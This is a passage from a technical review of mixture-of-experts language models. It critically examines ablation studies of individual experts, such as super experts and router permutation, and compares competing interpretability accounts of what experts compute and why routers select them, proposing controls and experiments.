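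The pattern also varied between training runs. The normalized mutual information between the choice of expert and the operation averaged 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so in some runs the choice of expert hardly depended on the operation. Smithline and Mascioli suspect that small differences early in training determine which expert specialises in which operation, and they treat this specialisation as a tendency rather than a dependable property of the architecture.

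### Three experts out of 6,144

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found experts that matter far more than their activation frequency can explain. They looked for unusually large values in the experts' outputs. The largest values in Qwen3-30B-A3B were 744, 540 and 430, from one expert in each of three early layers. They call these three experts "super experts". The next-highest expert reached only 63.5.

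| Model | Super experts removed | Average benchmark score | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 89.6 → 42.4 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 37.8 → 9.8 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 57.3 → 24.3 | 3.84 → 6.23 |

Removing random experts instead left all three models' average scores within 0.2 points of the original. In Qwen3, it raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, which is a loss increase of about 0.001 nats, whereas removing the super experts raised the loss by 1.93 nats. This gap is too large to explain by super experts possibly being active more often. The average Qwen3 expert is active for one token in 16, so an expert that processed every token would be active 16 times as often, and 16 times 0.001 is only about 0.02 nats.

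The super experts matter because attention depends on their huge outputs. These outputs create extreme values in the hidden states of a few tokens, and the values persist through nearly all later layers. The affected tokens become attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention from other tokens. Removing the super experts makes the sinks collapse and changes how attention is distributed throughout the text.

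An expert could therefore be essential because of how it processes a single token. If that token occurs once in a 2,000-token text, processing it adds only 0.05 percentage points to the expert's activation frequency.

The audit would probably have missed such an expert. It sampled 200 positions per cell, measured only the loss on the next token and tested none of the layers where Su and colleagues found DeepSeek-V2-Lite's super experts. So early layers can be redundant for most tokens and still contain a few essential experts.

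Removing experts can also cause a model to fail almost completely at long reasoning tasks, where errors accumulate, even when its loss on ordinary text rises only modestly. Removing ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, raised perplexity from 3.33 to 5.18. This is a rise in loss of 0.44 nats, less than a quarter of the rise in Qwen3. Yet DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 4.0% on one mathematics benchmark and from 79.3% to zero on another.

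### Boosting or weakening frequently selected experts

Differences in activation frequency can still help researchers find experts that affect performance. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often each expert was active on general text and on text in a particular language or subject. An expert was called specialised if its frequency was higher on the particular text than on general text by more than a threshold, often 30 percentage points.

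Suppressing many of the language experts in the middle layers did little harm, as did suppressing mathematics or medicine experts in the early and late layers. Suppressing language experts in the early and late layers, or mathematics or medicine experts in the middle layers, caused large drops in performance. So a large difference in activation frequency predicted harm in some layers but not in others.

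Suppression never improved performance, so the researchers also tried boosting experts. They identified mathematics and medicine experts from English text, then raised these experts' router scores in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. The table shows average accuracy across the non-English languages, with the number of boosted experts in brackets. Phi-3.5-MoE is a Microsoft model that selects two of 16 experts per layer.

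| Model | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% (22) | 68.2% → 69.1% (23) |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% (12) | 57.8% → 58.8% (2) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% → 71.5% (9) | 63.8% → 64.5% (6) |

Accuracy rose in all six cases. In English, mathematics scores fell slightly in all three models, presumably because they already use these experts enough. Boosting language experts as well tended to cancel the gains. Boosting experts slightly outside the middle layers lowered accuracy.

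Bandarkar and colleagues chose the threshold and the strength of the boost separately for each model, so some of these small gains may come from picking the best of many settings. A gain from boosting an expert also shows only that the model can benefit from using it more, not that removing it would hurt the model.

*What Gets Activated* compares experts chosen from routing records with experts chosen by intervention. Its "domain experts" are those the router selects often and with high certainty for a domain. To find "driver experts", the researchers disturbed the experts' router scores and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then weakened each group by multiplying its scores by a factor such as 0.8. The table shows the drop in accuracy, averaged over Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE.

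| Task | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions in television dialogue | 6.7 points | 9.6 points |
| School mathematics | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |
| MMLU exam questions | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |

Weakening some of the experts chosen from routing records hurt performance, but for two of the three tasks, the driver experts, which were chosen by intervention, were more important. This is unsurprising, since the researchers selected driver experts because the model's output was sensitive to their scores.

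There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The paper reports no comparison with random experts, so weakening any frequently used expert might do similar damage. Multiplying an expert's score by 0.8 weakens the expert only if the score is positive, because a score of −1.0 rises to −0.8. The published mathematics results may also contain a copying error, because the results of boosting the two groups are identical to four decimal places in all three models, although the results of weakening them differ.

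### Removing or reshuffling most of a layer

*MoE Lens* reports that DeepSeekMoE's perplexity rose by about 5% (0.05 nats of loss) when the model used only the expert with the highest routing weight instead of all six active experts. The paper concludes that the top expert contributes most and the others contribute little.

Keeping only the top-ranked expert raised perplexity by about 5%, but this would show that the expert has a special role only if keeping a different one, such as the sixth-ranked, gave much worse results. The increase might have been small because the model's two shared experts kept running. In OLMoE's early layers, removing the seven highest-weighted experts also did little harm.

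The paper also compares the hidden state after adding the top expert's output with the hidden state after adding all six outputs, and finds cosine similarities of up to 0.95. But both vectors include the hidden state from before the experts ran, which can be much larger than the experts' outputs, so the similarity can be high even when the outputs differ. Suppose the earlier hidden state is (10, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1) and all six together add (0, −1). The outputs point in opposite directions, yet the sums, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Comparing the outputs alone would avoid this problem.

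Removing several experts together can raise the loss by a different amount than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. If experts A and B do the same job, removing either might leave the loss unchanged, while removing both raises it by 0.4 nats. Testing one expert at a time would make both look dispensable. *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective* addresses this with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages an expert's added benefit over every order in which the experts could join. In this example, whichever of A and B joins first lowers the loss by 0.4 nats and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 0.2. Computing exact values for many experts would take too long, so the method estimates them from random samples.

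In Expert Divergence Learning, Li and colleagues kept all the experts but randomly permuted the rows of one layer's router matrix. If patents normally go to expert 1 and recipes to expert 2, swapping those two rows sends patents to expert 2 and recipes to expert 1. The set of activation frequencies stays the same at first, but the frequencies now belong to different experts. If the experts were interchangeable, the model's predictions would not change.

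Removal raised perplexity in every layer, most sharply in layers 0, 4 and 14 of 16. In layer 4, perplexity rose much more for the model trained with 49 domain labels than for the others. That model also had the most distinct routing patterns for English, Chinese and mathematics in this layer, so differences in counts coincided with differences in function there.

Permuting a layer's experts tests the layer as a whole, so it can't be used to identify which experts matter. It can also do more damage than removing an expert, because each token receives an output meant for other tokens instead of no output. This may be why permuting a layer can do serious damage even where removing single experts does not. Setting the layer's entire output to zero would be a useful comparison, because it would test whether using the wrong experts is worse than using none.

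### Controls for a removal test

Suppose an expert is active for 30% of law tokens and 8% of code tokens, and removing it raises the loss on law by 0.050 nats. To interpret that increase, a researcher needs to compare it with the effects of removing other experts. In this invented example, all the experts come from the same layer, and the random row averages over many experts.

| Expert removed | Frequency, law / code | Rise in loss, law / code | Rise per active token, law / code |
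|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected law expert | 30% / 8% | 0.050 / 0.012 | 0.17 / 0.15 |
| Random expert | 12.5% / 12.5% | 0.018 / 0.018 | 0.14 / 0.14 |
| Equally frequent expert | 30% / 30% | 0.045 / 0.042 | 0.15 / 0.14 |

Removing random experts shows how much damage to expect from any removal. Without this comparison, a researcher can easily mistake ordinary damage for evidence that the experts being tested have a special role. The random experts should come from the same layers as the tested ones, and there should be the same number of them. Zhou and colleagues, for example, did more harm by inhibiting random Mixtral experts than by inhibiting the ones they had linked to retrieved documents.

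In the example, removing the suspected law expert hurts performance on law almost three times as much as removing a random expert. This comparison is biased because the researcher chose the suspected expert for its high frequency on law, so a random expert processes fewer law tokens. The bias can be extreme. In *Geometric Routing*, a random expert is active for only about 1% of tokens, and blocking one had no measurable effect.

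Comparing the suspected expert with an equally frequent one removes this bias. In the example, removing the equally frequent expert raises the loss on law by 0.045 nats, nearly as much as the 0.050 from removing the suspected expert. Most of the suspected expert's apparent importance therefore comes from its frequency. The test that masked DeepSeek-V2-Lite's committee lacked this control. Matching the experts' average routing weight too would be even better, since two equally frequent experts can receive very different weights.

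Testing the model on an unrelated task shows whether the damage from removing an expert is specific to one subject. Removing the suspected law expert harms performance on law four times as much as on code, but the router selects that expert almost four times as often on law, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Per active token, the harm is 0.17 nats for law and 0.15 for code, so the difference is little evidence of specialised knowledge. Dividing by frequency is only a rough correction, because removing an expert can also affect tokens it didn't process. Removing super experts lowered scores on every benchmark tested, so the damage in their case was general.

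Experiments should use the same removal method throughout, because blocking an expert lets another take its place, while zeroing its output does not. They should also select the expert on one set of documents and measure the damage on another, with enough tokens to include the rare ones whose predictions get much worse. Reporting the average, the median and the worst 5% would show whether an expert helps many tokens a little or a few tokens a lot.

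## What does an expert compute when it is active?

Removing an expert shows how much a model depends on it, but little about what the expert computes. In 2026, three groups tried to describe what whole layers of experts compute and reached different conclusions. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, in *SAE Interprets MoE*, find specialists in subfields such as Java or geometry. Lasy and colleagues argue that a typical expert covers a collection of unrelated features. The groups disagree partly because they measured different things.

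### Why a selected expert may add almost nothing

In most current models, each neuron of an expert is the product of two numbers. It has two learned vectors, *p* and *q*, and computes

neuron = Swish(*p* · *h*) × (*q* · *h*), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If *q* · *h* is 2, the neuron's value is 11.97 when *p* · *h* is 6 and −0.03 when *p* · *h* is −6. When a token makes *p* · *h* strongly negative for nearly all of an expert's neurons, the expert's output is close to zero, however large its routing weight.

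Ahrac and colleagues found that router scores correlate with how strongly an expert's neurons respond, so selection still carries some information about the response. But they standardised scores and responses separately for each expert, so the correlation doesn't show that the highest-scoring expert does the most for a given token. They also measured the overall size of *p* · *h* and *q* · *h* before Swish, so strongly negative values count as a large response even though they switch the neurons off.

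The length of the expert's contribution, its routing weight times the length of its output vector, is a more direct measure, but it leaves out direction. *RAZOR* (2026), which describes a pruning method, shows that experts with equal weights and equally long outputs can differ in how much their removal changes the layer's output. Suppose three experts each have a weight of 1/3 and their outputs are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the layer's output is (0.33, 0). If we delete one expert and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, the output moves by 0.33 if the deleted expert is one of the first two and by 0.67 if it is the third.

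### Labelling experts by their largest contributions

Herbst and colleagues use the length of the contribution to find text on which an expert acts strongly.

1. Take one random 32-token passage from each document until the sample has two million tokens.
2. Score every passage by the longest contribution the expert makes to any of its tokens, and keep the 40 highest-scoring passages.
3. Show a language model 20 of them, marking the tokens with the longest contributions and listing the three next tokens that each contribution promotes most.
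4. Have the model write a label of 3 to 12 words.
5. In a separate call, show a language model the label, ten of the remaining passages and ten top passages from other experts in the layer, and ask which ones fit.

The promoted tokens come from the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output matrix directly to the expert's contribution, as if no later layers followed. It is unreliable in early layers, where hidden states are still far from a prediction.

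The labels cover all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues grade them with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted passages that are correct) and recall (the share of correct passages that the scorer accepts). Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. Lasy and colleagues point out that a scorer could reach 0.67 on this test by accepting every passage.

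The labels also describe only a tiny part of what an expert does. An OLMoE expert with average use processes 250,000 of the two million tokens, but its label and the test of that label both rely on its peaks in 40 passages. If an expert has several functions and one of them produces the largest outputs, this procedure will identify only that function.

In one published failure, for example, the abbreviation "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages for expert 5 in OLMoE's layer 11, so the label described an expert that completes abbreviations. In the other passages, the expert completed words such as "Answers" and "jungle", as well as file paths and web addresses. The scorer rejected these, which gave a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46.

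Herbst and colleagues had reason to expect that one label per expert would be enough. They trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as "verb" or "inside a fraction", from one or a few neurons. A single neuron often sufficed in the six sparse models but much less often in the six dense ones. However, the test favours sparse models because each concept's score comes from the best component in the whole model. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while the dense OLMo-7B has 32 layers.

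The classifiers for an expert also used only the tokens routed to it, so the examples with and without the concept may no longer be balanced. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95. Even if every neuron were monosemantic, an OLMoE expert's 1,024 neurons could represent 1,024 unrelated concepts.

### Testing the labels in new sentences

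A label may fit old passages without predicting what the expert does in new ones. To test this, Herbst and colleagues picked ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 test cases per expert from the expert's label alone. Each case has a trigger word, which should activate the expert, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target's score.

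In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. In a control test on sentences written for other experts in the layer, the router did not select the labelled expert in 80% of cases.

The control result is weaker than it sounds, because OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts, so an expert with average use is idle for 87.5% of tokens anyway. Ranking in the top eight also requires little more than being selected, since unselected experts contribute nothing. The informative results are how much more often the experts were selected for their own sentences and the cases in which they ranked first. These results support the labels as predictions of when an expert acts, but they don't show that the model needs the expert, because the researchers calculated each contribution without removing anything.

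### What experts receive and what they promote

To test whether experts specialise in broad subjects or narrow tasks, Herbst and colleagues compared the tokens an expert receives with the tokens it promotes. They scored both with the chance-corrected Jensen-Shannon divergence described earlier, using 10 to 5,000 clusters of related tokens.

In OLMoE, experts' specialisation in the tokens they receive rises early in the network and again in the middle layers. Their specialisation in the tokens they promote rises sharply in the late layers, and much more with 5,000 clusters than with ten. The researchers conclude that late experts perform narrow tasks, since an expert that specialises in a broad subject should already stand out with ten clusters. The table gives the scores for three experts.

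| OLMoE expert | F1 of label | Tokens received, 10 → 5,000 clusters | Tokens promoted, 10 → 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17: closes LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.35 |
| Layer 14, expert 59: role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.03 → 0.10 | 0.11 → 0.42 |
| Layer 9, expert 60: Asian and African names | 0.88 | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.03 → 0.13 |

A hypothetical layer with ten equally common broad topics, each made up of ten equally common fine clusters, shows the reasoning behind the comparison. An expert that promotes all the words of one topic evenly scores 0.76 at both resolutions. An expert that promotes one fine cluster from each topic scores 0 at the broad resolution and 0.76 at the fine one.

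The bracket expert and the role-playing expert both follow the second pattern, even though the role-playing expert covers a narrow topic. A steep rise therefore shows that an expert's output is narrow, but not whether the expert specializes in a task or a topic.

The scores for received tokens also ignore context, so they can miss an expert's topic. The router sends the role-playing expert mostly common words such as "and" and "into", so its score is low. Yet its strongest contributions occur in discussions of games, where it promotes words like "raid" and "spell".

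### Splitting a feature among experts

Zhuo and colleagues derived the categories from the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a few active features, on the combined output of the experts in a layer. They trained a separate one for each of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each autoencoder has about a million features, of which at most 100 are active for any token.

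The autoencoder computes the value *f* of an active feature from the layer's output *y*, using a learned vector *a* and a constant *b*:

*f* = *a* · *y* + *b*

The layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, *y* = Σ gᵢEᵢ(*h*). The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so

*f* = Σ gᵢ (*a* · Eᵢ(*h*)) + *b*

Each term in the sum is one expert's part of the feature. The split is exact and requires no approximation or further training.

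For example, expert 1 has a weight of 0.7 and returns (1, 0), and expert 2 has a weight of 0.3 and returns (1, 3). The layer's output is (1, 0.9).

| Feature | Part from expert 1 | Part from expert 2 | Constant | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with *a* = (1, 2) | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| B, with *a* = (1, −1) | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

Expert 2 supplies three-quarters of what the experts add to feature A, although it has less than half of expert 1's routing weight.

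Feature B shows that the shares leave out suppression, although the split itself is exact. Zhuo and colleagues set negative parts to zero before computing each expert's share, because they never observe the cases in which a negative part was strong enough to switch a feature off. Expert 1 therefore gets a 100% share of feature B and expert 2 gets none, even though the feature would rise from 0.1 to 0.7 without expert 2's output. In layer 30, an average of 1.29 of the eight selected experts have a negative part set to zero.

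### How concentrated the contributions are

The researchers sorted the eight experts' shares from largest to smallest for each token and active feature in layer 30, then averaged the shares at each rank. They did the same with the routing weights. The last column of the table gives the values that sorting alone would produce if every way of dividing each total among eight experts were equally likely.

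| Rank | Routing weight | Share of feature | Random division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.512 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.185 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.115 | 0.152 |
| 8 | 0.074 | 0.005 | 0.016 |

The largest contributor supplies about half of a feature on average, more than twice the largest routing weight. Zhuo and colleagues take this as evidence of real preferences. The random column suggests that sorting explains a good part of the steepness, because some expert always ranks first. Repeating the calculation with random vectors in place of the features' vectors would show how much of the steepness sorting doesn't explain.

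The averages for named experts are better evidence because chance differences between tokens cancel out. The researchers averaged each expert's share of a feature over all tokens where the feature was active, and called an expert dominant if its average was at least 20%. In layer 30, 62.1% of features had exactly one dominant expert, 23.0% had two and 13.6% had none. The figures for the other two layers are similar.

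Any two experts shared very few dominant features, which the paper presents as a further sign of a division of labour. But this largely follows from the previous result. If only a quarter of features have more than one dominant expert, and those features are spread over 8,128 pairs of experts, the average pair can't share many.

### From Java to fitness

To describe each expert, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 of the features it dominates in layer 30. A language model explained each feature from ten passages and from the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then wrote a label of at most nine words for the expert, based on the most frequent words in those explanations. It then sorted all 128 labels into 11 groups.

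Computing was the largest group, with 28 experts, followed by text form (such as punctuation and page layout) with 21 and mathematics with 20. Expert 50 covers Java and expert 57 covers front-end web code. A language model labelled 86.7% of expert 50's sampled features as concerning Java, compared with 1.9% of features from other experts. The share of features matching the expert's own topic was 78.6% for the front-end expert, 78.1% for a geometry expert and 59.1% for one on arithmetic and polynomials. The paper gives these percentages only for these four experts, so they don't show how coherent a typical expert is.

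At least a dozen of the 128 published labels combine very different subjects. Expert 72 is labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", and other labels pair string manipulation with recipes, Python with *Star Wars*, and Christian theology with role-playing games. More experts may mix subjects than the labels show, because the model was prompted to drop lighter themes that didn't fit into nine words.

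Expert 72 also shows why token counts can miss an expert's role. The words the router sends it most often are "the", "and" and "of", but one of its features is active only at the symbol "<=" in a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. A token count would include the "<=" but wouldn't show that it was part of a binary search.

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the computing and mathematics groups have many experts because Qwen3's training data contained a lot of both. But the group sizes may also reflect the autoencoder's training text. A quarter of that text was step-by-step reasoning, so the autoencoder may have learned unusually many features for code and mathematics. The autoencoder also failed to reconstruct 25.1% of the variance in layer 30's output, compared with 12.6% in layer 4 and 7.6% in layer 46. The experts' labels don't cover anything they contribute to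 this unreconstructed variance.

### What predicts that an expert will be selected

Lasy and colleagues ask instead why the router selects an expert. They observe that text contains far more narrow categories than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. According to the domain specialisation hypothesis, these categories are related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Lasy and colleagues propose the superposed specialisation hypothesis, in which each expert handles unrelated categories.

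One of the paper's two arguments for expecting an expert to handle unrelated categories builds on superposition, in which several features share dimensions. This sharing causes little interference if the features are rarely active together. Words about bruises and words about diodes seldom appear together, so a single expert could handle both with little confusion. But related categories often need the same knowledge, and grouping them in one expert avoids storing it twice. The argument therefore holds only if avoiding interference helps the model more than sharing knowledge does.

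The other argument is that balancing the load over small batches spreads each subject over many experts, so every expert ends up with pieces of many subjects. The large, mixed batches used for Qwen3 should weaken this effect, which could help explain why the Qwen3 experts that Zhuo and colleagues studied look fairly coherent.

RouterInterp, the paper's method, uses sparse autoencoders trained on hidden states instead of expert outputs. For each expert, it computes a margin, the expert's router score minus the score it has to beat to be selected. It then estimates how much each active feature raises the margin:

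effect ≈ feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient of the margin)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the margin fastest. A feature ranks highly if it supports the expert much more when the router selects that expert than when it doesn't. Each feature counts for only one expert.

Lasy and colleagues took the top 20 features of every expert, had a language model explain them, and sorted the explanations into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer. They compare these averages with the one cluster expected if each expert specialised in a single domain and the 16.6 expected if features were assigned at random.

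The two reference points, one cluster for a coherent domain and 16.6 for chance, exaggerate the gap between the hypotheses. The average expert in these models processes 12.5% of tokens. If the 50 clusters were equally common, an expert would need about six clusters to receive that many tokens, even if it handled only neighbouring topics. The chance value of 16.6 assumes that clusters are equal in size, and it would be lower if they were not. For example, if five clusters held half of all features, 20 random features would fall into about 13.4 clusters. On these rough assumptions, the observed 11 is still closer to chance than to a coherent domain, but the evidence is less one-sided than a comparison with one cluster suggests. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a proper chance value.

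### How well the explanations predict routing

RouterInterp turns an expert's top 45 features into a single description. For each feature, a language model receives passages in which the feature is active, including some where the router selects the expert and some where it doesn't. For expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description lists bruises and other injuries, code and formal notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

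Another language model then used each description to pick out, from 100 passages, 15 that activated the expert. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Labels from the largest contributions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Lookup of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp beat the token lookup by about 65% on gpt-oss-20b (the conference abstract by Lasy and colleagues gave 57%). Descriptions that a language model wrote from whole passages, without the features, scored 0.42, so the gain doesn't come from using a language model alone. These descriptions were too broad, with a recall of 0.81 but a precision of only 0.30. In a small check on 150 passages, the scoring model agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

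A score of 0.49 still leaves much of the routing unexplained. RouterInterp's descriptions also get longer as they include more features, and a longer description is more likely to match a given passage. But precision rose to 0.47, so the added detail did more than make the descriptions match more passages.

### Why the conclusions differ

| | Narrow tasks | Subfields | Unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
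| What the labels explain | Largest contributions | Features of the layer's output | Selection |
| Models | OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE |
| Evidence behind each label | 20 passages | Up to 2,000 features | 45 features |
| Passages in the test | 10 right, 10 wrong | None | 15 right, 85 wrong |

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between when an expert is selected and what it outputs. Suppose the router selects an expert for many kinds of text, but the expert makes large contributions only when a LaTeX bracket needs closing. "Closes LaTeX brackets" would then accurately describe its main effect. If 10% of the passages in which it is selected contain such brackets, the label would have a recall of 0.10 as a predictor of selection, and an F1 of at most 0.18. The low scores that Lasy and colleagues report for labels based on contributions,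 including zeros for 19% of OLMoE's experts, therefore don't show that those labels misdescribe the output.

The choice of examples further increases the differences between the results. Interpreting an expert from forty extreme passages favours finding a single theme. RouterInterp assigns each feature to only one expert, which may have the opposite effect because it splits up groups of related features that several experts share.

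The results also depend on how the labels are scored. RouterInterp's precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b imply that the scorer accepted about 64% of the right passages and 13% of the wrong ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, those rates would give an F1 of about 0.72. Most of the labels from Herbst and colleagues score above 0.8, but their scorer accepted looser matches, and their right passages were extreme examples, which are probably easier to recognise.

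Differences between the models can't explain all of the disagreement, because two of the groups studied the last layer of OLMoE. The bracket expert, with its perfect F1, is in the same layer as experts whose features cover 10.8 clusters on average. Model differences may still matter for the Java and geometry experts. The average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes half the share of tokens that one in gpt-oss-20b or OLMoE does, so its experts can be narrower.

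An expert can prefer one domain and still be mixed, apparently because it contains neurons for several domains. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranks neurons by how much they add to the layer's output, including the routing weight, and takes the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. For each domain, 13% to 23% of experts held most of the neurons exclusive to it. These experts also held neurons for other domains, so a domain corresponds to groups of neurons in several experts, not to whole experts.

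The evidence best supports the view that many experts have a recognisable main theme in what they add to the hidden state, often alongside unrelated themes, although the router also sends them much text outside that main theme. The claim that each expert performs a single narrow task goes too far because it relies on experts' most extreme activations. There is good evidence that the router selects experts for unrelated collections of text, but weaker evidence that their outputs are equally mixed. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's neurons could be monosemantic even if its routing is not.

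### What would decide between the accounts

OLMoE's last layer is a good place for a direct comparison, since results already exist for two of the methods.

1. Record selections and contributions for the same tokens.
2. For each expert, sample passages with large, medium and small contributions.
3. Write labels by all three methods, with the same limit on length.
4. Test every label twice, once on whether it predicts selection and once on whether it predicts a large contribution.
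5. Repeat the labelling with features shuffled among the experts, to find out how coherent a random collection looks.

A short label with one theme should predict both medium and extreme contributions if experts perform narrow tasks. If they cover unrelated features instead, the label should miss most of those features, and only a list of themes should predict the contributions well.

Even a list of themes would not show whether the expert does several jobs or applies one operation to different inputs. Lasy and colleagues raise this question without testing it. For the gpt-oss expert that receives both bruises and diodes, one could check whether the two kinds of word activate the same neurons and move the hidden state in the same direction. If they do, the expert applies one operation to both, whereas separate neurons and different effects would mean it does two jobs.

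A separate dictionary of features for each expert would make such comparisons easier. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained 128 small dictionaries, one per expert, for one layer of Google's sparse model Gemma 4 26B-A4B. For each token, they used only the dictionaries of the selected experts. The dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs. When they scrambled which dictionary belonged to which expert, the figure fell to 38.7%. Knowing the expert therefore helps describe its output, although part of the advantage is built in, because each expert can write to at most a quarter of the output's dimensions. Bistras and Johnson haven't yet examined what the features mean, so it is unknown whether each dictionary covers one theme or many.

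Removing an expert would be the most direct test of its output label. Zhuo and colleagues predict that removal should mainly affect the features the expert dominates. If they are right, zeroing the Java expert's output should weaken Java features far more than zeroing another expert that is equally active on Java code. The test should also record features that become stronger, because the published shares leave out what an expert suppresses.
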